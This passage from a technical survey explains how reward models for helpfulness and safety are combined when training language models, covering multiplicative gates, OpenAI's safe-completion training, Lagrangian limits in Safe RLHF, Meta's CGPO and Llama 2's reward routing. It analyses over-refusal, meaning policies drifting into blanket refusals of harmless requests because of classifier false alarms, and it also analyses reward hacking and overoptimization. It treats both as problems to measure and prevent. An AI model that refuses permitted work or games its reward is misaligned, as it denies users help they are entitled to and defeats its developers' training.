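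Suppose the developer multiplies the safety probability by the helpfulness model's raw score instead of the rubric score. The products are 0.40 for A, −0.99 for B and 2.25 for C, so C scores highest. Subtracting 5 from every helpfulness score leaves the model's predicted preferences unchanged, but the products become −0.10, −5.94 and −2.25, and A scores highest. When helpfulness is negative, a lower safety probability raises the reward by bringing the product closer to zero. Z-scores have the same problem because some are always negative unless all the scores are equal. The probability of beating a reference response, described earlier, avoids this problem.

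A safety scale that doesn't start at zero can also weaken the gate. If a judge grades safety from 1 to 5 and the developer divides the grade by 5, even the most dangerous response keeps a fifth of its helpfulness score.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, work out how the second score enters a GRPO update. For a task reward $R$ and a second score $S$ with group means $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$, subtracting the group mean from the sum $R+\lambda S$ leaves

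$$(R-\mu_R)+\lambda(S-\mu_S)$$

while for the product $RS$ it leaves

$$R\,(S-\mu_S)+\mu_S\,(R-\mu_R)-\sigma_{RS}$$

where $\sigma_{RS}$ is the covariance of the two scores. In the sum, the second score has a fixed weight $\lambda$, so the policy can raise its reward through $S$ even while doing the task badly. In the product, $R$ itself acts as the weight.

Their second score measured brevity. Every weighted sum they tried made the model shorten its answers quickly and do worse at the task. When they multiplied the scores instead, the model reached 44.0 on the 2024 AIME competition using 8,760 tokens per answer, compared with 41.0 and 12,885 tokens for standard GRPO.

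When the main scores are equal, small differences in another score can still determine which answers the product favors. Li and colleagues prove that if every answer in a group has the highest task reward, any answer longer than average gets a negative advantage, however weak the length term is. They leave such groups out of training. The classifier's tiny differences on the baking question would have the same effect if the answers were equally helpful.

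### OpenAI's safe-completion training

The best-documented use of multiplying scores for safety is OpenAI's. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, had learned to decide from the request whether to comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows o3 refusing one wording of a hazardous request and fully answering another that asked for the same information. The alternative it proposes, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to judge the response instead of the user's apparent intent.

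The training has two main stages. For the first, a reasoning model sees a prompt together with the safety policy for its category, and chooses between three kinds of response:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless;
- high-level guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright;
- a polite refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, if no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

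A judge model removes examples with unsafe answers. The model being trained then learns to imitate the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the safety policy in the prompt.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, two reward models score the final response. The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline or minor violations. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

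$$r = h\cdot s$$

A response can get a high $h$ through *direct* helpfulness, which means doing what the user asked, or *indirect* helpfulness, which means supporting the user's wellbeing and goals through relevant alternatives or a clear, well-reasoned refusal.

This definition makes refusing worthwhile. A complete but dangerous answer with $h=1$ and $s=0$ gets a reward of zero. If $h$ measured only direct help, a refusal would also get close to zero, and training would hardly distinguish between the two. When indirect help counts, a refusal that explains the danger and suggests a lawful alternative might score $h=0.6$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.6. A flat refusal with $h=0.1$ would get only 0.1.

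OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, which now tests whether a response would materially lower the barrier to causing harm. In one of the paper's examples, the model may answer a question about car thieves' strategies only with a broad overview of commonly known methods. In the running example, C would probably pass and A would not. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

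### What OpenAI's two comparisons show

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had a setup similar to o4-mini's and differed only in their method of safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, training data and general ability.

They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. A reasoning model labelled each response safe or unsafe and graded the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts by intent into benign, malicious and *dual-use*, meaning the purpose could be legitimate or harmful. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five human reviewers judged each comparison without seeing OpenAI's policy. Another set had 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless.

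| Measure | Controlled pair: refusal training to safe completion | Production pair: o3 to GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, dual-use prompts | Higher | 9 points higher |
| Safety, malicious prompts | Similar | 10 points higher |
| Helpfulness of safe answers, malicious prompts | More than 1 point higher | Higher |
| Responses that reviewers rated safe | 87% to 90% | 85% to 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness, human reviewers | 30% against 53% | 32% against 56% |
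| Responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe | Down by a third | Down by half |
| Safety, biological prompts | Similar | Substantially higher |
| Helpfulness of safe answers, biological prompts | About 0.5 points higher | Substantially higher |

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made the model more helpful without making it less safe overall. Safety improved on dual-use prompts but fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Much larger safety gains appear only in the production pair, where GPT-5's greater ability may explain part of them.

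In both pairs, unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful after safe-completion training. On the biological prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. These percentages don't measure how often either model gave an unsafe response, and they again come from the production pair.

The automatic helpfulness grades partly reflect what the new method rewards. A flat refusal gets 1, safety education gets 2 and useful alternatives get 3, so a model can gain a point on malicious prompts just by refusing more constructively. But the human reviewers also preferred the new responses for helpfulness and the overall balance between helpfulness and safety.

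Neither pair isolates the effect of multiplying the scores. The controlled models differed in their training examples as well as their reward, and OpenAI did not compare multiplication with a weighted sum or a threshold.

### Safe completion in 2026

OpenAI changed the heading of its main safety results from "Disallowed Content" in the GPT-5.6 system card to "Safe Completions" in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The newer section includes versions of the tests for users under 18 and for AI agents, where the actions count as well as the final answer. OpenAI found that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in the trade-off between handling harmful requests safely and helping with legitimate ones.

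The main measure, the *safe completion rate*, checks only that the policy does not forbid the response or the actions, so a flat refusal passes. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately. The results are for the whole model and don't show whether OpenAI still multiplies two scores or how much doing so would contribute.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), to be stricter about dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

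Judging outputs doesn't guarantee that a model behaves consistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) kept the task the same while varying the apparent intent, and found that models sometimes changed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase. They also gave answers that were abstract but still unsafe, so leaving out detail doesn't always make an answer safe.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a safety classifier wrongly flags 5% of safe answers. Full answers to harmless questions score 0.8 for helpfulness, while refusals score 0.3 and the classifier never flags them. The average reward for a full answer depends on what happens to the flagged ones:

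| Reward for a flagged answer | Average reward, full answers | Reward for refusing | False-alarm rate at which refusing pays equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 62.5% |
| −1 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 27.8% |
| −10 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 4.6% |

Answering is still much better than refusing when a flagged answer gets a reward of zero, but with a penalty of −10, refusing every question earns more on average, even though the classifier judges 95% of the full answers correctly. A developer who chooses such a penalty to be extra safe might end up with a model that refuses harmless requests. GRPO reduces this problem by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the advantage of answering in groups with no false alarms.

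The table assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across prompts. If they instead all fall on one prompt in twenty, perhaps because those prompts contain a word like "kill", every full answer to them gets zero and a refusal gets 0.30. The policy then learns to refuse such prompts, although the overall false-alarm rate is the same.

False alarms also make up a large share of flags when violations are rare. If 1% of responses are unsafe, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of safe responses, about 85% of the responses it flags are safe. Most of the zero rewards in training would go to safe responses.

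Every extra condition increases the risk. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by a series of yes-or-no criteria designed to prevent reward hacking:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y)=r(y)\prod_{j} s_j(y)$$

Failing a single criterion makes the reward zero. If five criteria each wrongly fail 5% of good responses, and the errors are independent, about 23% of good responses get zero.

Errors do accumulate in practice, though less quickly than if they were independent. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a grader for a model that answers questions about images. The grader scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but each response had about three criteria, and it got all of them right for only 87.3% of responses. In some of these errors, the grader was too lenient rather than too strict.

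### Just below and just above a threshold

If every response in a group falls below the hard threshold of 0.5, the policy can't learn which one came closest to being safe.

The gate can give the wrong response a higher reward when that response's safety probability is just above the threshold. Suppose a version of A leaves out one step, keeps its rubric score of 0.7 and has a safety probability of 0.51. With the threshold, it gets 0.70 and C gets only 0.60, so training favours the barely acceptable answer. Multiplying the scores ranks C higher, at 0.54 to 0.36.

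*SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), which trains an agent to adjust a chatbot's prompts, combines both rules. It uses a weighted product of quality and safety as the reward, but gives no reward below a critical safety level. The product still favours safer responses above that level, but the agent gains nothing from a small safety improvement that leaves a response below it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a penalty that grows with the distance below the threshold $\tau$:

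$$r=h-\lambda\max(0,\tau-s)$$

With $\tau=0.5$ and $\lambda=2$, A scores −0.10, and its score rises as it becomes safer, even before it reaches the threshold. But $\lambda$ has to be large enough, because if it were below 1, A would still score above the refusal. This formula also does nothing about responses just above the threshold.

Yu and colleagues use a tolerant gate. Their reward is a weighted sum of criteria, but it becomes zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Before applying the gate, they spread out each criterion's scores within the group of responses. If every response is below the threshold, the rescaled scores can't exceed 0.5, so none can get full credit, but the best one can still count as partly meeting the criterion and pass the gate. If $\tau=0.5$, raw scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 become 0, 0.17 and 0.5, which gives the policy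 something to learn from.

Their full method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average over 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Training only on checkable answers gave 76.4 to 77.4. The comparison changed the whole reward, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed. Yu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, which may have inflated both methods' results.

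### Softer and narrower gates

A soft gate reduces the reward gradually instead of removing it at a threshold. One test by Li and colleagues supports this approach, although it involved quality and length rather than safety. In chat training, they applied a length penalty only to responses whose quality exceeded a threshold. Every threshold they tried led to overly short responses and lower task rewards than standard GRPO, while multiplying the quality and length scores matched standard GRPO. However, the length penalty was tiny. A response of twice the average length lost only about 0.13% of its reward compared with an average one, so the result may not apply to a safety score that can remove most of the reward.

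A soft gate doesn't help much when a classifier is confidently wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* found that Qwen3Guard's average confidence in its false alarms was about 78%. If that means a safety probability of 0.22, multiplying it by a good answer's helpfulness score of 0.8 gives 0.18, still less than the 0.30 for refusing. If the same kind of prompt always triggers a false alarm, the developer has to correct the classifier.

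Grading severity can also soften a gate. A severity score of 0.5 should mean that the violation is minor, whereas a safety probability of 0.5 may mean that the classifier can't tell whether the response breaks the policy. OpenAI's safety score is meant to measure severity. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) also trains a scorer whose outputs, between 0 and 1, should reflect how serious a violation is under whatever safety policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's finding that unsafe answers became less harmful is consistent with grading severity, but neither of its comparisons tests grading separately.

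Another way to limit the damage from false alarms is to let a criterion veto only part of the reward. In *RUBAS*, breaking a strict criterion gives a penalty score to one dimension of the rubric, such as tool use, and the others still count. Ordinary code checks every criterion except the one that judges refusals, which should mean fewer false alarms. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a similar rule without the penalty. A response earns a dimension's weight only if it meets all of that dimension's criteria, and the reward is the sum of the weights earned. Under both rules, a false alarm affects only one dimension instead of the whole reward. But the same can be true of a real safety violation, so an unsafe response can still outscore a safe one.

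*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.1 on the harmfulness score for harmful prompts, which leaves the policy freer to explore different answers. Its only all-or-nothing gate is on format, where a programmatic check is less likely to be wrong.

Developers can also reduce the reward for refusing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that training only on a classifier's safety verdicts can lead to blanket refusals, and proposes a hybrid reward that includes a helpfulness model and is designed to keep refusals low.

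*AUDITPLAN* (2026) goes further and penalizes a safe answer given for the wrong reason. The policy first commits to a plan that should identify the threat in a request, and then answers. The base reward is +2 for a correct plan with a safe answer, −0.5 for a wrong plan with a safe answer, and −2 for a correct plan with an unsafe answer. A model that refuses everything without recognizing the threat therefore loses points. But a wrong plan with an *unsafe* answer gets 0, half a point more than with a safe answer. The full reward adds separate terms for safety and for leaking harmful content. These have to outweigh that half point, or a policy with a wrong plan would score higher by answering unsafely.

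## Setting limits on some scores while maximizing another

A gate applies to one response at a time. A developer can also limit the average harm of the policy's responses and look for the most helpful policy within that limit. The developer chooses the limit, and training determines the weight on the harm score needed to enforce it.

### From a limit to a weight

Let $r(x,y)$ be the helpfulness score of a response and $c(x,y)$ its *cost*, a score that rises with harm. For a policy $\pi$, let $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ be the average helpfulness and the average cost over the training prompts. The problem is

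$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where $d$ is the limit. The usual method combines the two averages in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. For each policy, we choose $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the term in brackets is positive, and $L$ falls without bound as $\lambda$ grows. If the policy stays below the limit, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda=0$, where it equals the policy's helpfulness. The policy with the highest minimum $L$ is therefore the most helpful one that meets the limit.

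Training searches for it by alternating between two steps:

1. With $\lambda$ fixed, improve the policy on the reward $r-\lambda c$, which is an ordinary weighted sum. The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every response and has no effect.
2. With the policy fixed, measure its average cost and update the multiplier, using a step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

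The learned weight on harm rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls, but never below zero, while the policy stays under it. The weight also adapts to the scale of the helpfulness score. If the developer multiplied every helpfulness score by ten, a fixed weight would become ten times too small, but a learned weight would grow about tenfold and the limit could stay the same.

### The running example with a limit

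Suppose the developer requires an average safety probability of at least 0.8 on the keyless-entry prompt. In the notation above, the cost is one minus the safety probability and $d$ is 0.2. We again leave out the rubric.

A policy that always gives the protective overview, C, has an average safety of 0.90, which is above the limit of 0.8. If it instead gives the working steps, A, a fraction $p$ of the time, its average helpfulness rises by $1.5p$ and its average safety falls by $0.8p$. Safety reaches the limit when $0.9-0.8p=0.8$, so the best policy gives A 12.5% of the time and C otherwise. Its average helpfulness is 2.69, compared with 2.5 for C alone.

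At the multiplier that belongs to this policy, A and C must have the same weighted sum, or training would favour one of them:

$$4.0+0.10\lambda=2.5+0.90\lambda\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=1.875$$

The multiplier is also a price. Raising the required safety by 0.01 costs about 0.019 points of average helpfulness.

As with the earlier mixture of A and B, no fixed weight selects this mixture. Below 1.875 the best policy always gives A, and above it the best policy always gives C. The moving multiplier produces the mixture over time. Suppose the multiplier starts at $\lambda=1$ with a step size of 0.5, and the policy adapts fully after each update. The policy gives A at first, so the multiplier rises by 0.35 per step until it passes 1.875. The policy then switches to C, and the multiplier falls by 0.05 per step until it reaches 1.85. At that point the policy gives A for one step, which raises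 the multiplier to 2.20. From then on, the policy gives A in one step out of every eight.

Over these eight steps, the policy gives A an average of 12.5% of the time, but at each step it gives only A or only C. If the developer stops training at the wrong step, the finished model always explains how to steal the car. A KL penalty reduces these swings by making the policy change gradually as the multiplier changes. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, the policy that just meets the limit gives A 13% of the time, B 4% and C 83%, at a multiplier of about 4.2.

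The next table shows how the best policy changes with the limit when there is no KL penalty.

| Required average safety | A: working steps | B: flat refusal | C: overview | Average helpfulness | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 3.25 | 1.875 |
| 0.80 | 12.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 2.69 | 1.875 |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.50 | 1.875 to 38.9 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 56% | 44% | 0.56 | 38.9 |

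Raising the limit from 0.90 to 0.95 replaces more than half of the useful overviews with flat refusals. No policy can meet a limit above 0.99, so the multiplier would grow forever.

### Average harm and harm in each response

The policy that meets the 0.8 limit still gives one user in eight working instructions for theft. A limit on every response would prevent this. If each response must have a safety probability of at least 0.8, only B and C qualify, and the best policy always gives C, just as it would under a veto.

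Averaging over many prompts can hide even more unsafe behavior. Suppose 95% of the training prompts are harmless questions, which the policy answers with a safety probability of 0.99, and 5% ask about theft. If the policy answers every theft question with A, its average safety is still 0.946, so it would meet a limit of 0.8 or even 0.94. A separate limit for risky prompts would catch this, but the developer would first have to sort the prompts by risk.

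An unbounded cost score makes it even easier for safe responses to offset harmful ones. If harmful responses score +5 and safe ones score −5, a policy that writes one harmful response in five has an average cost score of −3.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), at Peking University, applied the Lagrangian method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They first set a limit for every response, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average across responses instead.

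The annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. A limit, however, needs a score with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone can't provide. The researchers therefore trained the cost model on the safety labels as well. For a pair in which $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the loss is

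$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_h)-c(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_h\,c(y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. When the researchers used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost instead, training improved harmlessness much less, perhaps because a classifier's labels don't show which of two unsafe responses is worse.

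They updated the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(J_C-d)$$

The estimate of $J_C$ is a moving average of recent costs. The rule for updating the multiplier $\lambda$ reacts slowly when $\lambda$ is small. For the same violation, a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only about a hundredth as much as a multiplier of 1, so a policy that has been safe for a while could drift over the limit before the penalty recovers. The policy update divides the combined signal by $1+\lambda$, so a large multiplier gives safety more weight without making the whole update larger.

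Dai's team started from Alpaca-7B, a model based on the first LLaMA, and ran three rounds of annotation and training. They limited the average cost to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the next two. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model with new prompts and added the successful attacks to the training data. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Based on human comparisons, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to beating Alpaca in about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

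These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new data. To test the learned multiplier, the researchers trained with the reward $r-\nu c$, fixing $\nu$ at each of seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but improved the model less than the learned multiplier did, with GPT-4 as the judge.

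This result supports adjusting the weight during training, though not very strongly. A fixed weight between 0.5 and 5 may work better than the two the researchers tried, and the comparison used one small model that is now very old. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the same multiplier update and moving average for models that handle images as well as text.

### Limits on how far to raise a reward

A limit can also stop training from raising a helpfulness score too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studied this form of reward hacking using a second, "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgments. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same effect in both reinforcement learning and methods that train directly on preferences.

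In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) use the term *proxy point* for the score at which quality starts to fall. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply, and the intent score checks whether the reply has the same purpose, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged six other automatic measures of wording and variety.

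They found the proxy points in two ways. First, they trained on one reward at a time and found the score at which quality peaked for each. Second, they fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores, and it peaked at different scores. The rewards are correlated, so raising one also moves the other, and a score that is safe to aim for on its own may be too high or too low when both rewards are used. Limits from the joint surface led to better results than limits from the separate peaks.

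For the main experiments they set the limits at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, and tried three ways of using them:

- keep the policy as close as possible to the starting model while both scores reach at least their limits;
- do the same, but require both scores to equal their limits;
- maximize the weighted sum while both scores stay at or below their limits.

The version with exact targets did best, slightly ahead of the one with minimums. Its multipliers can become negative, so training lowers a score that has overshot its target. The version with minimums can't do this, and the intent score rose past its limit. The third version did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

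Ordinary PPO with fixed weights also did worse than the two best versions, even though the researchers chose its weights after ten trial runs, as many as they used to find the proxy points. The constrained version also held up better than PPO when they trained for three times as long, so fixed weights that suit one training length can be wrong for another.

Setting both limits 10% lower or 10% higher reduced the final quality, so a developer has to find the proxy points fairly accurately. Moskovitz and colleagues made the search more efficient by adjusting the limits within a single run, using occasional measurements of quality. In a test with three rewards, this method outperformed PPO with a third of the total training steps. The method still requires the true measure of quality, which for a real assistant would mean asking people or a trusted judge during training.

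The researchers also had to stabilize the multipliers. They limited their size, used little momentum in the updates so that old violations didn't keep affecting them, and relied on the rewards actually received, because early predictions of those rewards were often wrong. Even so, the theory guarantees only that the *average* of the policies and multipliers over training approaches the solution, and this guarantee requires further assumptions. The last policy may be far from the solution, as in the eight-step cycle above.

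These results show that limits help when a higher score doesn't mean higher quality. They provide little evidence of how often that happens, since the researchers deliberately chose a quality measure that eventually falls as either reward rises. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried the approach with a reward model based on a language model. The proxy point varied between runs, and the paper used the most conservative one.

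### Judges as constraints on every response

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta, 2024) returned to setting limits on every response. Its method, constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), maximizes a reward model's score while requiring every response to pass all the judges for its task and the policy to stay within a set KL divergence of the starting model. The judges include programmatic checks and language models that look for safety violations, factual errors or needless refusals.

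CGPO has no learned multiplier, and so no multiplier to oscillate. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and the judges divide them into those that pass everything and those that fail something. Xu and colleagues propose three ways to train on the result:

- **CRPG** gives a passing response its Bradley–Terry probability of beating a baseline response to the same prompt, and gives a failing response zero. It shrinks the reward as the response becomes more likely than under the starting model, then subtracts the batch average.
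- **CODPO** forms a preference pair from the highest-scoring response that passes and the lowest-scoring one that fails, then trains on it with DPO.
- **CRRAFT** discards failing responses and those that have drifted too far from the starting model. It then trains the policy to imitate the best remaining one, with more emphasis if that response clearly beats the baseline.

CRPG is the previous section's hard threshold in different notation. In the running example, with C as the baseline and a safety judge that fails only A, the rewards are 0 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.50 for C. If the batch contained only these three responses, subtracting the average reward would give −0.18, −0.15 and +0.32, before any reduction for drift. CODPO would prefer C to A and ignore the refusal, and CRRAFT would imitate C.

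The Meta team trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on five tasks, each with its own scorers. For prompts with harmful intent, they used a safety reward model and Llama Guard 2 as the judge. For general chat, they used a helpfulness reward model and judges for refusals, style and, on some prompts, factual accuracy. They allowed tasks with precise judges, such as mathematics, more responses per prompt and more drift from the starting model.

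The table shows some of the results, all in percent. The starting model had already gone through a short round of DPO. AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a comparison model, and HumanEval measures how many programming problems the model solves.

| Measure | Starting model | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
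| Arena-Hard | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| HumanEval, no examples in the prompt | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| Safety violations | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| False refusals | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

After PPO training, the model scored almost nothing on programming problems when the prompt contained no examples, but it solved 66% of them with four examples. The model could probably still program but had stopped presenting its code in a usable form. CRPG without any judges suffered a similar decline after about 180 training steps, so the judges help prevent it.

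It is less clear that treating the scores as constraints matters, because Xu and colleagues did not test a weighted sum of the same judges and reward models. Their PPO run used no judges and a single reward model trained on all the preference data together. Their abstract also reports a 7.4% improvement over PPO on AlpacaEval-2, which doesn't match the gains in the results table, 1.1 points for CRPG and 18.4 for CRRAFT.

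The last two rows of the table are more informative about safety. CRPG had the fewest false refusals and the most safety violations, while CODPO had the opposite result. Both used the same judges and reward models, so the method of training on the verdicts changed the balance between safety and helpfulness. The formal requirement that every response pass did not prevent violations on new prompts. Xu and colleagues prove under their assumptions that CRPG's violations, as the judges define them, approach zero with enough training.

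CGPO removes the need to tune multipliers, but someone has to build and run a large set of judges instead. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) notes that this takes extra computation. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) has since used CGPO to train models for reasoning.

### Errors in the cost score

Under GRPO, adding a constant to a scorer's outputs doesn't affect training on a weighted sum, but it does affect training with a limit. Suppose the safety classifier in the running example scores every response 0.15 too low, so that B gets 0.84 and C gets 0.75. To meet the limit of 0.8, the policy must now refuse 56% of the time, and the multiplier rises from 1.875 to 38.9, even though the responses themselves are the same. A developer therefore needs a better-calibrated classifier to use a limit than to use fixed weights.

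Errors in the other direction can switch the constraint off. If the policy learns a wording of the theft instructions that the classifier rates 0.85 safe, it can use that wording every time and stay within the limit. The multiplier then falls to zero, which also removes the penalty on responses the classifier correctly rates as unsafe, until they pull the average below 0.8. A fixed weight would not prevent the classifier's mistake, but it would keep penalizing those other responses.

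Collecting fresh labels each round, as Dai and colleagues did, is a partial remedy. Their cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. The added attack prompts may have made the later test data harder to classify.

A higher multiplier also can't help when every sampled response to a prompt is equally unsafe, because the safety scores then cancel out of GRPO's advantages.

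### Other ways to enforce a limit

Several newer methods change what the limit applies to. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of them. One is HC-RLHF (2025), which accounts for sampling error by requiring high confidence that the policy meets the limit. If the developer measures average safety on 200 responses from the mixture of A and C, the standard error is about 0.019, so the measured average must be about 0.83 to give 95% confidence that the true average is at least 0.8. The extra margin does not correct for systematic errors in the classifier.

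RAD, from 2026, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. In the usual form of such a rule, the policy may not exceed any given level of harm more often than a reference policy does. If the reference always gives C, a policy that occasionally gives the more harmful A breaks the rule, however safe its other answers are.

Other methods avoid reinforcement learning or the learned multiplier. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds the limit on expected cost to DPO, and SafeDPO (2025) solves a version of the constrained problem with supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. One simple version of such a penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each point by which average safety falls short of the limit, and nothing once the policy meets it. In the running example, any penalty above 1.875 per point leads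 to the same mixture as the learned multiplier, while a smaller one leads to a policy that always gives A. The developer can therefore choose a penalty safely above the multiplier without knowing the multiplier's exact value.

The 2026 method leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

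## Choosing the scorers by type of prompt

A separate limit for risky prompts requires the developer to sort the prompts by risk. Once the prompts have labels, the developer can also give each type its own scorers. For example, a safety classifier could score answers about car theft, a set of tests could score a sorting function, and a rubric judge could score a poem. This is *routing*, and it has four steps:

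1. Label each prompt by topic, by risk or by how its answers can be checked. The label can come from a person, a classifier or the dataset that supplied the prompt.
2. Look up the scorers and the combining rule for that label.
3. Score the responses.
4. Make the rewards comparable across types, so that one type doesn't dominate training just because its scorer uses larger numbers.

*Hard routing* gives each prompt one label and uses only the scorers for that label. *Soft routing* uses all the scorers but changes their weights from prompt to prompt. A *per-prompt specification* is a list of criteria and checks that the developer prepares for a single prompt before training.

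GRPO does most of the fourth step automatically because it standardizes the rewards for each prompt separately. Some recent methods don't divide by the standard deviation, so prompts whose rewards vary more get larger advantages. For example, if half the responses to a coding prompt pass the tests, their rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the rubric scores for a writing prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1, the coding prompt's advantages are typically five times as large.

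### Llama 2's switch between two reward models

Meta's developers used hard routing in 2023 to train Llama 2. They tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. With $R_s$ and $R_h$ as the safety and helpfulness scores, both between 0 and 1, the reward was

$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt has the tag or } R_s<0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They then converted $R_c$ to log-odds and *whitened* the results (rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Whitening made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. It came after the two kinds of score had been merged, so it didn't put them on the same scale. For example, if the safety scores varied three times as much as the helpfulness scores before whitening, they still did afterwards.

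The next table shows the rule applied to the keyless-entry example, with the classifier's probability as $R_s$. The entries are log-odds before whitening, with GRPO advantages in brackets.

| Response | Prompt tagged as risky | Prompt not tagged |
|---|---|---|
| A: working steps | −2.20 (−1.33) | −2.20 (−0.99) |
| B: flat refusal | 4.60 (+1.09) | −1.00 (−0.39) |
| C: overview with protective advice | 2.20 (+0.24) | 2.50 (+1.37) |

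With the tag, the refusal ranks first, and training encourages it more than four times as strongly as the overview. Without the tag, the overview ranks first and training discourages the refusal. The responses and their scores are the same in both cases, so whether the policy learns to refuse this question or to answer it carefully depends only on the tag.

The 0.15 threshold is meant to catch unsafe responses to untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The other 45% would get the helpfulness model's score if their prompts were untagged. If the classifier had given A a safety probability of 0.16 instead of 0.10, A would have scored 4.0 and ranked first.

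The safety net also mixes scores from two models within one group, so the helpfulness model's unknown constant can again change the ranking. If all its scores were 5 points lower, C would get −2.5 and B −6.0. A would keep its −2.20 from the safety score and rank first.

However, about a tenth of the training data for Meta's safety model was about helpfulness, so the model's scores partly reflected helpfulness as well as safety. This data made the model more accurate when both responses in a pair were safe. Such a model might rank the overview above the refusal even on a tagged prompt.

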